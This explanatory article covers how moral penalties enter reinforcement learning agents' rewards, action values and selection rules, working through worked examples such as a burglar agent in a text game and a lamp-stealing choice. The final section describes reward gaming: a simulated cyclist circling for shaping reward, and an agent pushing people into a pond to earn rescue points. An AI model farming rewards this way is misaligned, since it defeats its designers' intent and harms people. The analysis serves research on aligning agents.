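# Morally constrained reinforcement learning: reward shaping, moral weights and action selection rules

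## How a reinforcement learner chooses, and where a moral term can enter

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and over many attempts the agent learns to favour the actions that brought the most reward. Morally constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods for cases where the reward leaves out something people care about, such as whether anyone gets hurt. Most of these methods also score how wrong each action is and weigh that score against the reward.

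The text adventure game *Zork I* (1980) is a simple example. The player reads a description of a place, types a command, reads what happened, and scores points by collecting treasures. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) includes an excerpt in which an agent breaks into a house and steals from it, with the game's reward and a moral label shown beside the moves. In the kitchen, the game rewards the agent for something the label marks as wrong. The game doesn't deduct points for burglary, so an agent that learns only from the score learns to break in and steal.

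A reinforcement learner ranks its options by expected reward and picks the highest, as Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) explain in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*. The wrongness of an option does not affect its rank. Rewards for immoral actions are fairly common in text adventure games. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) found that 17.2% of the rewarded actions in expert walkthroughs of 25 such games were immoral by their annotations. Most rewarded actions were therefore harmless, but because the scoring ignores morality, an agent will learn to steal wherever stealing earns reward.

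### Rewards, action values and the Q-learning update

A state, s, is the condition of the world at one moment, including where the player stands, what is in the room and which doors are open. An action, a, is something the agent can do in that state, and the reward, r, is the number it receives after acting. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on the state, often by giving each action a probability. In a text game the agent sees only a description of part of the state, so designers use recent text in place of the full state. The agent that Ammanabrolu and colleagues built used the last two descriptions.

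Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Ammanabrolu and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a point ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a point now, and a point fifty steps away about 0.005. Their episodes ran to 100 steps, so a reward half an episode ahead had almost no influence on the agent's choices, and neither would a moral penalty delivered as reward at that distance.

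The action value, Q(s,a), is the total discounted reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s. Q-learning, the method behind most of the text-game agents in this literature, starts with arbitrary values and corrects them after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and max takes the highest of their values. The learning rate, η, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the value of the step after the agent takes it minus the value the agent had expected.

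Suppose the agent values taking a treasure at 8. Taking it earns 5 points and leads to a state whose best action the agent values at 10. With γ = 0.9, the step was worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, which is 6 more than the agent's estimate, so with η = 0.5 the new value is 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 11. Nothing in this calculation accounts for the treasure's owner. Because each update includes the best action value in the next state, a reward also raises the values of the earlier actions that lead to it. The treasure raises the value of being in the room, which raises the value of being in the house, and eventually climbing through the window has a high action value even though it earns no points itself. Any sizeable game has too many states for a table of values, so a neural network estimates Q from the text of the situation and the text of each candidate action.

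### Three ways to turn values into a choice

The agent also needs a rule for choosing an action based on these values. Under argmax selection, also called greedy selection, it always takes the action with the highest value. An agent that does this from the start of training may never discover that another action is better, so designers often add some randomness. Under epsilon-greedy selection, with a small probability ε the agent picks uniformly at random from all available actions, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest value.

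Softmax selection spreads the randomness according to value:

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/T)

The sum runs over all available actions b, so the probabilities add up to one. A high temperature T makes the probabilities more even, and a low T brings the choice closer to argmax.

Epsilon-greedy's random choices ignore value altogether. If ε is 0.1 and one of forty available actions is a murder, the learner will choose it at least once in 400 turns on average, however low its value. Under softmax, the chance of choosing the murder shrinks as its value falls, though it never quite reaches zero.

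Real agents sometimes combine rules. Hendrycks and colleagues sampled by softmax with no temperature setting, which is equivalent to T = 1. Text games often return a stock reply to a nonsensical command, and when that happened their agent took the highest-valued remaining action, so it used softmax on the first try and argmax on the second. The max in the Q-learning update assumes that the agent will choose the best action from the next step onwards. An agent that samples by softmax will not always do so, so its learned values slightly overestimate how well it will perform.

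### Four places for a moral term

Write m for the moral score of an action, higher meaning worse, and λ for the moral weight, the factor that multiplies m before it meets the task reward. The most direct place to put the product is the reward itself:

r′ = r − λm

This is reward shaping. The agent learns from r′ exactly as it would have learned from r, and the penalty spreads back to earlier actions as the treasure's reward did. For any fixed policy, the action value is the task value minus λ times the discounted sum of all moral scores from that action onward. If a lie leads to a killing three steps later and γ = 0.9, the lie carries its own penalty plus about 73% of the penalty for the killing. The designer can also score an action after seeing what it did, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge as an advantage of reward shaping. However, the agent has to receive the penalty to learn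 from it, which usually means doing some wrong during training. Most researchers have nonetheless started with reward shaping. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a systematic review of the field up to the start of 2024, lists 22 papers that modify the reward function, eight that modify the policy and three that modify the value function.

The moral term can instead enter at the moment of choice, after the agent has its task values:

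Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − λm(s,a)

The agent then applies argmax or softmax to Q′. The formula looks almost the same as the one for reward, but it subtracts only the score of the action being considered. The lie is therefore penalized only as a lie, and the killing is penalized only when the agent is choosing whether to kill. The advantage is that the penalty works from the first step of training, before the agent has harmed anyone. In the version Hendrycks and colleagues used, m is 1 if a classifier's score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. λ can also be a list of weights, one for each kind of wrongdoing, as in the formula that *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives for an earlier agent with an "artificial conscience".

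Mujtaba and colleagues themselves leave the values alone and average two sets of choice probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_task(a) + α P_moral(a)

P_task is the softmax of the task values. P_moral comes from classifiers that rate each action for attributes such as killing or deception, and it is high for actions that appear free of them. The mixing share, α, runs from 0, which leaves the task policy unchanged, to 1, which uses only the moral policy. Because both terms are probabilities, the designer doesn't have to decide how many game points a theft is worth. But averaging can never reduce an action's probability below (1 − α) times its task probability. If the task policy assigns theft a probability of 90% and α is 0.5, the chance of theft is at least 45%, even if the moral policy assigns it zero.

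A constraint does away with the exchange rate in another way. The designer states how much harm is tolerable and asks for the best task performance within that limit:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ mₜ ] ≤ d

E stands for the expected value under the agent's policy, t counts steps, and d is the cap. According to Ammanabrolu and colleagues, this is the usual form in safe exploration, where the aim is to keep a robot or program from doing damage while it learns. It has been rarer in machine ethics. Vishwanath and colleagues put only three papers under constrained or safe reinforcement learning. The cap applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally have a terrible episode. Algorithms commonly turn the cap back into a penalty and raise its weight, λ, for as long as the agent exceeds the cap. The algorithm therefore finds λ, whereas in reward shaping the designer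 picks it.

### What "policy shaping" means

The name "policy shaping" causes some confusion, because different papers attach it to different formulas. It goes back to 2013, when Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed a way for a human teacher to help an agent learn. The teacher watches and labels moves "right" or "wrong". From the labels, and an estimate of how reliable they are, the method computes a probability that each action is the best one. It then multiplies this by the probability that the agent has worked out from its own experience. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) writes the rule out in full, which in the present notation is

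P(a) = P_task(a) P_human(a) / Σ P_task(b) P_human(b)

Multiplying probabilities gives very different results from averaging them. If the agent's own experience gives theft a probability of 90% and leaving the goods alone 10%, and human feedback gives theft 1%, the probability of theft is about 8% under the product rule and about 45% under an equal average.

Griffith and colleagues tested their method against several rivals in small versions of *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*. One rival was reward shaping, and another was "action biasing", which added a weighted feedback term to the action values and took the argmax. If the weight is constant and the feedback is a moral score with a minus sign, action biasing becomes Q − λm, the formula that Hendrycks and colleagues later published as policy shaping. Griffith and colleagues had coined that name for their own method, not for action biasing. Mujtaba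 and colleagues use it for the average, and also cite the 2013 paper. A survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), distinguishes reward shaping, value shaping and policy shaping, and describes policy shaping as having the widest range of implementations. In its now common broad sense, the term covers any change to the action values or probabilities at the moment of choice, as opposed to a change in the reward.

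Griffith and colleagues multiplied probabilities because that is the Bayes-optimal way to combine independent sources of evidence about the same question. In their games, the teacher and the reward both gave evidence about which move was best for winning. A moral score and a game score measure different things, so the original justification does not cover combining them, even when the method goes by the same name. Choosing to multiply, add or average them is a decision about how much each should count, which the designer has to make because probability theory does not settle it.

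### Where moral scores come from

All four formulas assume that m is known. In a game, people can assign its values by hand. Annotators working with Hendrycks and colleagues spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of game source code and graded harmful acts from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. They judged how wrong each act was in itself, without considering whether something else in the story might outweigh it.

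Ammanabrolu and colleagues later showed 210 of the annotated moments, in context, to crowdworkers. The workers agreed with the label of good or bad 67% of the time, but with the exact label, including who was affected and how severely, only 24% of the time. The first two formulas multiply m by the weight λ, so a severity grade that is off by a factor of two has the same effect as an equal error in λ.

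Outside an annotated game, a classifier usually has to predict the score from text. In Swoboda and Lauwaert's bookshop example, the sentence "I return the book on its shelf" might score −1, and smuggling the book out without paying might score +2. The classifier in the 2021 work by Hendrycks and colleagues reached 63.4% accuracy on a hard test of everyday moral judgement. The classifiers that Mujtaba and colleagues trained on annotated games averaged 88.8% accuracy across attributes, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The newer classifiers had an average recall of 89.6%, so they missed roughly one offending action in ten. To find out how much of an agent's misconduct results from classifier errors, researchers replace the classifier with an oracle, which reads the true annotations, and run the agent again.

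Logical rules are a third source. In a "vegan" version of *Pac-Man*, which Vishwanath and colleagues found in two papers, eating a ghost counts as unethical, and a rule can flag that act without any prediction. Rules are exact for the cases their author foresaw but give no guidance on others. Researchers also use human data more directly, by inferring a reward function from an expert's demonstrations or by training a model on people's stated judgements. Delphi, the model that supplied the scores for Ammanabrolu and colleagues, learned from 1.7 million such judgements.

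### Three parts of exposure

How much harm an agent does depends on more than its scruples. The expected harm in one episode is

Σ N(s) Σ π(a|s) m(s,a)

where the outer sum runs over states and the inner one over the actions on offer in each. N(s) is how often the agent reaches state s. Exposure therefore has three parts: the situations the agent reaches, the morally salient actions (good or bad, as opposed to neutral) that it is offered there, and the ones it takes.

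An agent that gets stuck at the first puzzle will look well behaved because it encounters few moral choices. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore started their agents at five points spread along an expert walkthrough, and a baseline agent then encountered 240% more distinct moral annotations than when it started only from the opening.

The choice of which actions to offer an agent matters because it cannot consider them all. *Zork I* allows on the order of 10¹⁴ possible commands at each step, so a language model narrows these to a short list, which contained forty commands in the work of Ammanabrolu and colleagues. When they kept an existing agent's moral penalty but gave the agent a list-writing model trained on more gameplay, average harm rose from 1.48 to 2.16, while game completion rose from 3.39% to 3.62%. They concluded that the extra training data was skewed towards harmful actions.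 Some of the increase in harm may come from the agent getting further into the games, but progress grew by about 7% and harm by nearly half, so the change in the list probably accounts for most of it.

A penalty on action values directly affects only which of the available actions the agent takes. With an oracle for the moral scores and a large weight on the penalty, the agent that Hendrycks and colleagues tested committed wrongs only in situations where it had no better option. Preventing those wrongs requires either changing the available actions or keeping the agent out of such situations. Ammanabrolu and colleagues changed the actions by training the model that lists them to leave out harmful commands. A penalty in the reward can keep the agent out of such situations if the discount factor is high enough for the penalty to affect the earlier choices that lead to them.

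## What the weight and the selection rule do to a single choice

An agent in a dark house needs light, and a neighbour owns a lamp. The agent can steal the lamp, ask for it, or wait until morning. Suppose that after training its action values are 3 for stealing, 2 for asking (the neighbour may refuse) and 0 for waiting. Stealing has a moral score of 1, and the other two actions score 0. Without a moral term, the agent ranks stealing first. How large the weight λ must be to change this depends on the rule that turns values into a choice. The arithmetic is the same whether the designer puts the penalty in the reward or subtracts it at the moment of choice, as long as no later act carries its own penalty.

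### The argmax threshold

An argmax agent compares actions by Q − λm, so a harmful action h loses to a less harmful alternative b once

λ > [Q(h) − Q(b)] / [m(h) − m(b)]

The numerator is the task value the agent gains by choosing the harmful action, and the denominator is how much morally worse that action is. Theft gains 1 over asking and is worse by 1, so it loses to asking when λ passes 1. It gains 3 over waiting and is also worse by 1, so it loses to waiting only when λ passes 3. The agent stops stealing once any alternative scores higher, so the smallest ratio sets the threshold, which here is λ = 1. The agent steals every time at a weight of 0.9 and never at 1.1, and raising the weight to a million changes nothing further.

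The threshold also depends on which actions are on the agent's list. If the model that writes the list leaves out asking, the agent must choose between stealing and waiting, and a weight of 2, which was more than enough before, no longer prevents the theft.

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) checked the threshold in a small simulated world where a program can bring water to a thirsty person or carry on with a task of its own. Helping earns 3 points of thanks. If the penalty for neglecting the person is c points, the program neglects them when the reward for its own task exceeds 3 + c. Balogh tried penalties of 1, 3, 10, 100 and 1,000 and found thresholds of 4, 6, 13, 103 and 1,003. A high enough reward therefore always outweighs a fixed penalty. At an exact tie, the harmful action is still among the best options, so whether the program does harm depends on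 how it breaks ties.

Balogh proves that if every task value lies between −M and M, a penalty above 2M guarantees that an argmax agent never picks a forbidden action while a permitted one is available. If values in the lamp example can range from −3 to 3, any λ above 6 gives this guarantee. If the values have no limit and the designer does not change those of permitted actions, only an infinite penalty gives it, which is equivalent to a veto that removes the forbidden action from the options.

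### How softmax changes the odds

With the penalty in place, the softmax weight of each action splits into a product:

exp[(Q − λm)/T] = exp(Q/T) × exp(−λm/T)

The factor exp(Q/T) is what the action had before the penalty. The penalty therefore multiplies the odds of a harmful action against a harmless one by exp(−λm/T). For any two actions a and b,

P(a)/P(b) = exp{[Q(a) − Q(b)]/T} × exp{−λ[m(a) − m(b)]/T}

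At T = 1 and with no penalty, stealing, asking and waiting have weights of e³ = 20.1, e² = 7.4 and e⁰ = 1. The chance of theft is 20.1/28.5, or 71%, which gives odds of about 2.4 to 1. A λ of 1.5 multiplies those odds by 0.22 and lowers the chance to 35%. A λ of 10 multiplies them by 0.000045 and lowers the chance to about 1 in 9,200. The factor shrinks as λ grows, but no finite λ makes it zero.

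The chance of theft under three selection rules, with T = 1 for softmax and ε = 0.1 for epsilon-greedy, is:

| Moral weight λ | Argmax | Softmax | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 71% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 59% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 35% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.01% | 3.3% |

When λ is below the threshold, argmax does more harm than softmax because it always steals, while softmax steals only some of the time. Above the threshold argmax does less harm, because softmax still steals occasionally. Across a range of situations, an argmax agent does harm exactly when the ratio of task gain to moral cost exceeds λ. If λ is above nearly all of those ratios, argmax is the better choice. If λ is below most of them, the randomness of softmax prevents some harm, but only by making the agent worse at getting what it values.

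A guarantee proved for argmax can fail under softmax. As an alternative to the infinite penalty, Balogh squeezes the values of forbidden actions into the range from 0 to 1 and those of permitted actions into the range from 1 to 2. An argmax agent then always picks a permitted action, however large its task values become. But if the lamp agent chooses by softmax over the squeezed values at T = 1, it steals 19% of the time, because the values of its best and worst options are now less than 2 apart.

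### Repetition, temperature and scale

Even a 0.01% chance of theft per choice matters when an agent makes many choices. If the lamp agent faces the same choice a hundred times at λ = 10, the chance of at least one theft is about 1%. Over ten thousand choices it is about 66%. An argmax agent in the same position would never steal at λ = 10, but at λ = 0.5 it would steal every time, whereas a softmax agent would steal about 59 times in a hundred.

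The designer can choose λ by first deciding what chance of theft is tolerable. At T = 1, getting the lamp agent below 1% takes a λ of about 5.5, and each further tenfold reduction requires raising λ by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. The required λ rises with temperature. Raising T to 5 while leaving λ at 10 increases the chance of theft from 0.01% to 9%, and λ would have to rise to about 44 to bring it back to 0.01%.

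Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove a general version of this for agents that maximise reward and randomness together, whose best policy is a softmax. No finite penalty makes such a policy exactly safe, because every action keeps some probability. A large enough penalty can push the probability of each unsafe action below any level the designer chooses, but in their grid world a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty. They propose training the agent with softmax and then having it always take its most probable action. This is argmax selection, which needs only a finite penalty.

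Lowering the temperature is not always safer, however. At λ = 0.5 theft is still the highest-valued action after the penalty, so lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raises the chance of theft from 59% to 99%. Even above the threshold, lowering the temperature can slightly raise the chance of theft at first. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, shows that as a softmax chooser becomes more sensitive to value, an option's probability rises as long as its value exceeds the average value of the options, weighted by their current probabilities. At λ = 1.5 theft is worth 1.5 after the penalty, less than asking but more than waiting. The agent steals a third of the time at a very high temperature and 36% of the time at T = 2, and the chance falls towards zero only as the temperature drops further.

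Helzner also notes that multiplying all the values by a constant has the same effect on softmax as dividing the temperature by it. The scale of the task reward therefore matters as much as λ, and readers need the range of the Q-values to judge how strict a weight is. If the game awarded ten times as many points, the lamp agent's values would be 30, 20 and 0. A λ of 10 would then be exactly at the argmax threshold, and a softmax agent at T = 1 would steal half the time. Hendrycks and colleagues used a weight of 10 in all their experiments and described it as "a large value that effectively bans" the actions their classifier flags. With their softmax at T = 1, the weight divides the odds of a flagged action by about 22,000. That is close to a ban when the Q-values differ by a few points, but a flagged action worth 10 points more than the alternative would still be chosen half the time.

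### Subtracting from values is multiplying probabilities

The softmax formula also settles part of the confusion over what policy shaping means. Writing P(a) for the agent's choice probability before the penalty, the probability afterwards is

P′(a) = P(a) exp(−λm(a)/T) / Σ P(b) exp(−λm(b)/T)

This is the product rule of Griffith and colleagues, with exp(−λm/T) replacing the probability from human feedback. So under softmax, subtracting a penalty from the action values is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Averaging two policies is a different operation, and no single value of λ reproduces it across situations.

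Research on safe reinforcement learning has arrived at the same form. A shield is a component that checks an agent's proposed actions against a safety rule, and early shields rejected any action that broke the rule. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, instead multiply each action's probability by the chance that the action is safe, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. In their driving example, there is an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 0.28, and the shield multiplies its probability by 0.28 before rescaling. At T = 1, subtracting a penalty of 1.27 from its action value would have the same effect. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024) points out that a graded shield like this lets risky actions happen occasionally,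 unlike shields that block them outright. Only an action with no chance of being safe gets the equivalent of an infinite penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) restates the rule and adds that the shield normally judges only the next action, and that making it look further ahead can be cumbersome.

The multiplying form lets us compare a moral weight with the reliability of the judge behind it. Griffith and colleagues calculate that if a teacher's labels are correct with probability C, each "wrong" label should divide the odds that the action is the best one by C/(1 − C). For a teacher who is right 80% of the time, that means dividing by 4, which is the effect of a penalty of 1.39 at T = 1. A weight of 10 divides the odds by about 22,000, which would suit a judge who errs about once in 22,000 labels. The classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues used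 was 63.4% accurate, which corresponds to a penalty of about 0.55. A weight of 10 is therefore far larger than the classifier's accuracy justifies, and makes sense only as a decision to give up a lot of task reward to avoid whatever the classifier flags, including its false alarms.

*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) treats human feedback as guidance for learning a task. Most of its methods reduce the weight of that feedback after each episode so that the agent ends up relying on the task reward. That is reasonable when the feedback only helps the agent learn faster. But if a moral weight faded in the same way, the softmax lamp agent would go back to stealing 71% of the time.

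### Random exploration and mixed policies

Neither λ nor value affects an epsilon-greedy agent's random picks. With ε = 0.1 and three options, the lamp agent steals in 3.3% of its choices at any λ above the threshold, whether 1.5 or 10,000. Over a hundred choices, it is 97% likely to steal at least once.

The same gap can occur in methods that rank their objectives and never trade one off against another. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out an algorithm in which each objective in turn removes the actions that do badly by it, and the agent chooses among the rest. But the algorithm makes its random draw from the full list of actions, before any filtering. Even if avoiding harm were the top objective, the agent would still do harm whenever the draw landed on a harmful action. Drawing only from the actions that pass the moral filter would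 close the gap, but the agent would then never try an action that the filter removes by mistake.

Mixing policies leaves a higher probability of the wrong action than the penalty does, because that probability cannot fall below (1 − α) times its value under the task policy. For the lamp agent, whose task policy steals 71% of the time, this floor is 35% at α = 0.5 and still 7% at α = 0.9. Getting below 1% requires α to exceed 0.985, at which point the task policy has almost no effect on the choice. With the penalty at λ = 10, theft is almost eliminated, but the agent is still more than seven times as likely to ask as to wait. With mixing at α = 0.985, the agent would wait almost half the time if the moral policy were indifferent between asking and waiting.

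Knox and Stone tested a version of mixing called control sharing, in which the agent has a set probability of taking the action with the highest feedback rating and otherwise chooses as usual. Control sharing has the same floor. The floor disappears if the agent takes the most probable action in the mixture instead of sampling from it. With a moral policy split evenly between asking and waiting, the lamp agent would stop stealing once α passed 0.47.

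The moral policy itself may not be strict. Mujtaba and colleagues build theirs by turning each classifier's output into action probabilities and averaging these across classifiers with equal weight. In their main experiments they steer one attribute at a time, which avoids dilution. But suppose a designer used ten classifiers, and only the one for stealing distinguished between the lamp agent's options. The other nine would each give theft a probability of one third, so the averaged moral policy would give it a probability of 30%, even with no task policy involved.

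A floor on an action's probability can also be useful, because it keeps good actions available when the classifier is wrong. If the classifier wrongly flags asking, a λ of 10 nearly eliminates it, whereas an equal mixture keeps at least half of the 26% probability that the task policy gave it. The mixture limits the damage either policy can do alone, so it suits a designer who has little trust in either, but not one who needs a particular action to be rare.

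### Equal penalties, long lists and ties

Both argmax and softmax depend only on differences between values, so adding the same amount to every option does not affect the choice. If all three options in the lamp example had a moral score of 1, the penalty would cancel out, and the softmax agent would steal 71% of the time at any λ. A large weight therefore cannot prevent wrongs when the agent has no morally better option.

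Thresholding reduces each wrong to a yes-or-no flag, so theft and murder get the same penalty. If those are the only choices, the penalties cancel and the choice depends only on the game score. Multiplying λ by the annotators' severity grades, which put murder one step above theft, would make the penalty for murder larger by λ.

A hard rule has a different problem when every action breaks it, because it leaves the agent with nothing to do. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield that normally allows any action with a high enough chance of staying safe over a set number of steps. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those within a small margin of the safest one. This fallback requires a risk estimate for each action, because labelling every action "unsafe" wouldn't show which is safest.

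Equal moral penalties still change the agent's choices in a mixture of policies. When every option carries the same penalty, the moral policy gives each the same probability, so at α = 0.5 the lamp agent's probability of taking its most valued action falls from 71% to 52%. This makes the agent worse at its task without making anyone better off.

The number of options also matters, but only when the agent picks at random. Text games often accept many phrasings of one act, such as "take lamp", "grab lamp" and "steal lamp". Suppose a list of forty commands contains 39 ways to steal the lamp, each worth 3, and one way to ask for it, worth 2. At λ = 1.5 an argmax agent asks, as before. A softmax agent at T = 1 steals 96% of the time, because each theft is less likely than asking but the 39 together are far more likely. Massiani and colleagues express this as a bound: if each unsafe action has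 a probability of at most δ, the total can be as high as δ times the number of unsafe actions. To offset the increase from one theft command to 39, λ has to rise by ln 39, or about 3.7. Adding harmless options has the opposite effect. Ten ways of asking, each worth 2, would cut the chance of theft from 71% to 21% with no moral term.

Sometimes the task gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. Hendrycks and colleagues show a scene from one of their games in which the agent can help a victim, leave without helping, steal from the victim or destroy evidence, and the game awards zero points for each. Suppose the four action values are also equal and the three wrongs each have a moral score of 1. An argmax agent then helps at any λ above zero. For a softmax agent at T = 1, a λ of 0.1 raises the chance of helping only from 25% to 27%. When several morally neutral actions tie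 for the highest value, the penalty does not distinguish between them. A softmax agent is equally likely to choose each, while an argmax agent follows its tie-breaking rule, which may be arbitrary, such as taking the first action listed.

### When the classifier errs

A classifier usually returns a number between 0 and 1, and the designer can either multiply λ by that number or apply the full λ whenever the number passes a threshold. Suppose the classifier gives stealing 0.9, asking 0.3 because it sounds a little pushy, and waiting 0. At λ = 10, the graded penalty lowers the value of asking from 2 to −1, which is below the value of waiting. The softmax agent then waits 73% of the time and usually doesn't get the lamp. With a threshold of 0.5, asking carries no penalty, and the agent asks 88% of the time. The chance of theft is below 0.2% under both methods.

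Thresholding does badly when a score falls just below the threshold. If the classifier gives stealing a score of 0.45, the thresholded penalty is zero and the agent steals 71% of the time, compared with 14% under the graded penalty.

In the text games, thresholded scores worked better than graded ones. The agent that Hendrycks and colleagues tested caused an average harm of 1.90 per episode and completed 3.64% of the game with thresholded scores, compared with 2.42 and 3.08% with graded scores. They attribute the difference to small errors in the graded scores, which are multiplied by 10 and disturb the ranking of harmless actions.

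Yang and colleagues argue for graded scores because sensors are noisy and safety is a matter of degree. However, their shield reduces the probability of a suspect action much less than a graded penalty with λ = 10 does. For an action with a 30% chance of being unsafe, the shield multiplies the probability by 0.7, while the graded penalty multiplies it by 0.05. At a 90% chance, the factors are 0.1 and about 0.0001. If the lamp classifier's scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0 were accurate probabilities of wrongdoing, an agent using the shield would ask 63% of the time but still steal 25% of the time. The text-game result is therefore evidence against combining a noisy graded score with a very large weight, but it does not show that graded scores are worse in general.

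## What can be proved about moral rewards over many steps

The lamp example involves a single choice. In most tasks an agent makes many, and an early choice can determine which harms it can cause later. A penalty in the reward and a penalty applied when the agent selects an action are then no longer interchangeable.

### The gate example

Suppose an agent can open a gate or go around it. Going around earns 6 points and ends the episode. Behind the gate, the agent can do something harmful for 10 points or refrain for 0. Opening the gate harms nobody, so its moral score is 0, while the harmful act scores 1. The moral weight λ is 20, later rewards count in full (γ = 1), and the agent chooses by argmax.

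If the penalty applies only when the agent chooses an action, the agent learns its action values from the task reward alone. It values opening the gate at 10, because these values are calculated as if it will take the highest-valued action inside, which is the harmful one. The agent opens the gate, but the penalty then lowers the value of the harmful act to −10, so it refrains and earns 0. It causes no harm but misses the 6 points it could have earned. If the harmful act is the only action available inside, the agent takes it despite the penalty.

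If the same penalty is part of the reward, the agent learns that the harmful act is worth −10. The best value it can get behind the gate is then 0, which is also the value of opening the gate, so the agent goes around it.

| Where the penalty enters | Agent can refrain inside | Harm is the only action inside |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Opens, does harm, earns 10 | Opens, does harm, earns 10 |
| Moment of choice | Opens, refrains, earns 0 | Opens, does harm, earns 10 |
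| Reward | Goes round, earns 6 | Goes round, earns 6 |

The penalty in the reward also works at a lower weight. Any λ above 4 keeps the agent out, because it brings 10 − λ below 6, whereas at the moment of choice λ must exceed 10 before the agent refrains. But with a weight of 5, an agent that ends up behind the gate by accident still does the harm, because the harmful act is worth 5 and refraining is worth 0.

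A designer who wants to keep the penalty at the moment of choice can partly fix the problem by training the task values on what the agent does with the penalty in place. After the agent has refrained from harm a few times, the value of opening the gate drops to 0 and the agent starts going round. This doesn't help when the only action inside the gate is harmful, because opening the gate still leads to 10 task points. A fuller fix is to learn a second value for each action, the total harm that will follow it, and subtract λ times that total from the task value. If both values assume the same later behaviour, this ranks actions the same way as putting the penalty in the reward.

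### Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add rewards only to speed up learning, and want the best policy to stay as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe for this purpose. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following term to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

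F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever numbers the designer picks for Φ, every policy that was best before is still best, and no new policy becomes best.

The proof is short. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, starts from the equation that the best action values satisfy:

Q(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

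Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The two terms after r add up to F, so Q(s,a) − Φ(s) satisfies the equation for the optimal action values under the new reward, r + F. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it does not change the ranking of the actions. The values of any fixed policy also change by −Φ(s), so policies that were nearly optimal stay nearly optimal. With γ = 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually ends the episode and that the end state has a potential of 0.

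Suppose a designer gives the inside of a house a potential of −20 to discourage burglary. With γ = 1, the agent loses 20 points when it enters and gets 20 back when it leaves. The two cancel whether or not it steals, so the total reward for stealing is unchanged. A moral term meant to change the best policy therefore cannot be a difference in potentials. The usual penalty, −λm, does not have this form, because an agent that loses points for stealing does not get them back when it leaves.

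Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that, given the same experience, a Q-learner that receives a potential-based term F makes the same choices as one that never receives it but starts with Φ(s) added to its action values. This holds for argmax, epsilon-greedy and softmax selection. The burglar's potential would act as an initial bias against entering houses, which the agent would lose as it learned what the houses contain.

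Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. In a particular environment, it may leave the best policy unchanged, as when a penalty of 0.5 did not stop the lamp agent from stealing.

### Moral rewards that an agent can farm

With γ = 1, potential-based terms add up to zero over any loop that returns the agent to its starting state. Other added rewards can give a loop a positive total. In Klassen's example, a bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal on the right. To help it learn, the designer adds 3 points for each step to the right. Each step to the right then earns 2 points and each step back loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 point per round. With no discounting, doing this forever earns more than reaching the goal. A potential that rises by 3 with each position to the right also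 adds 3 points for a step to the right, but it subtracts 3 for a step back, so each round loses 2 points, as it did originally. Randløv and Alstrøm met this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the start.

Rewards for good deeds carry the same risk. Suppose an agent earns 5 points for pulling someone out of a pond and loses 1 point for each action it takes. If pushing people in carries no further penalty, a push followed by a rescue earns a net 3 points before discounting. With γ = 0.9, repeating this forever has a discounted return of about 13.7 points, so the agent will prefer it to any task with a lower return.

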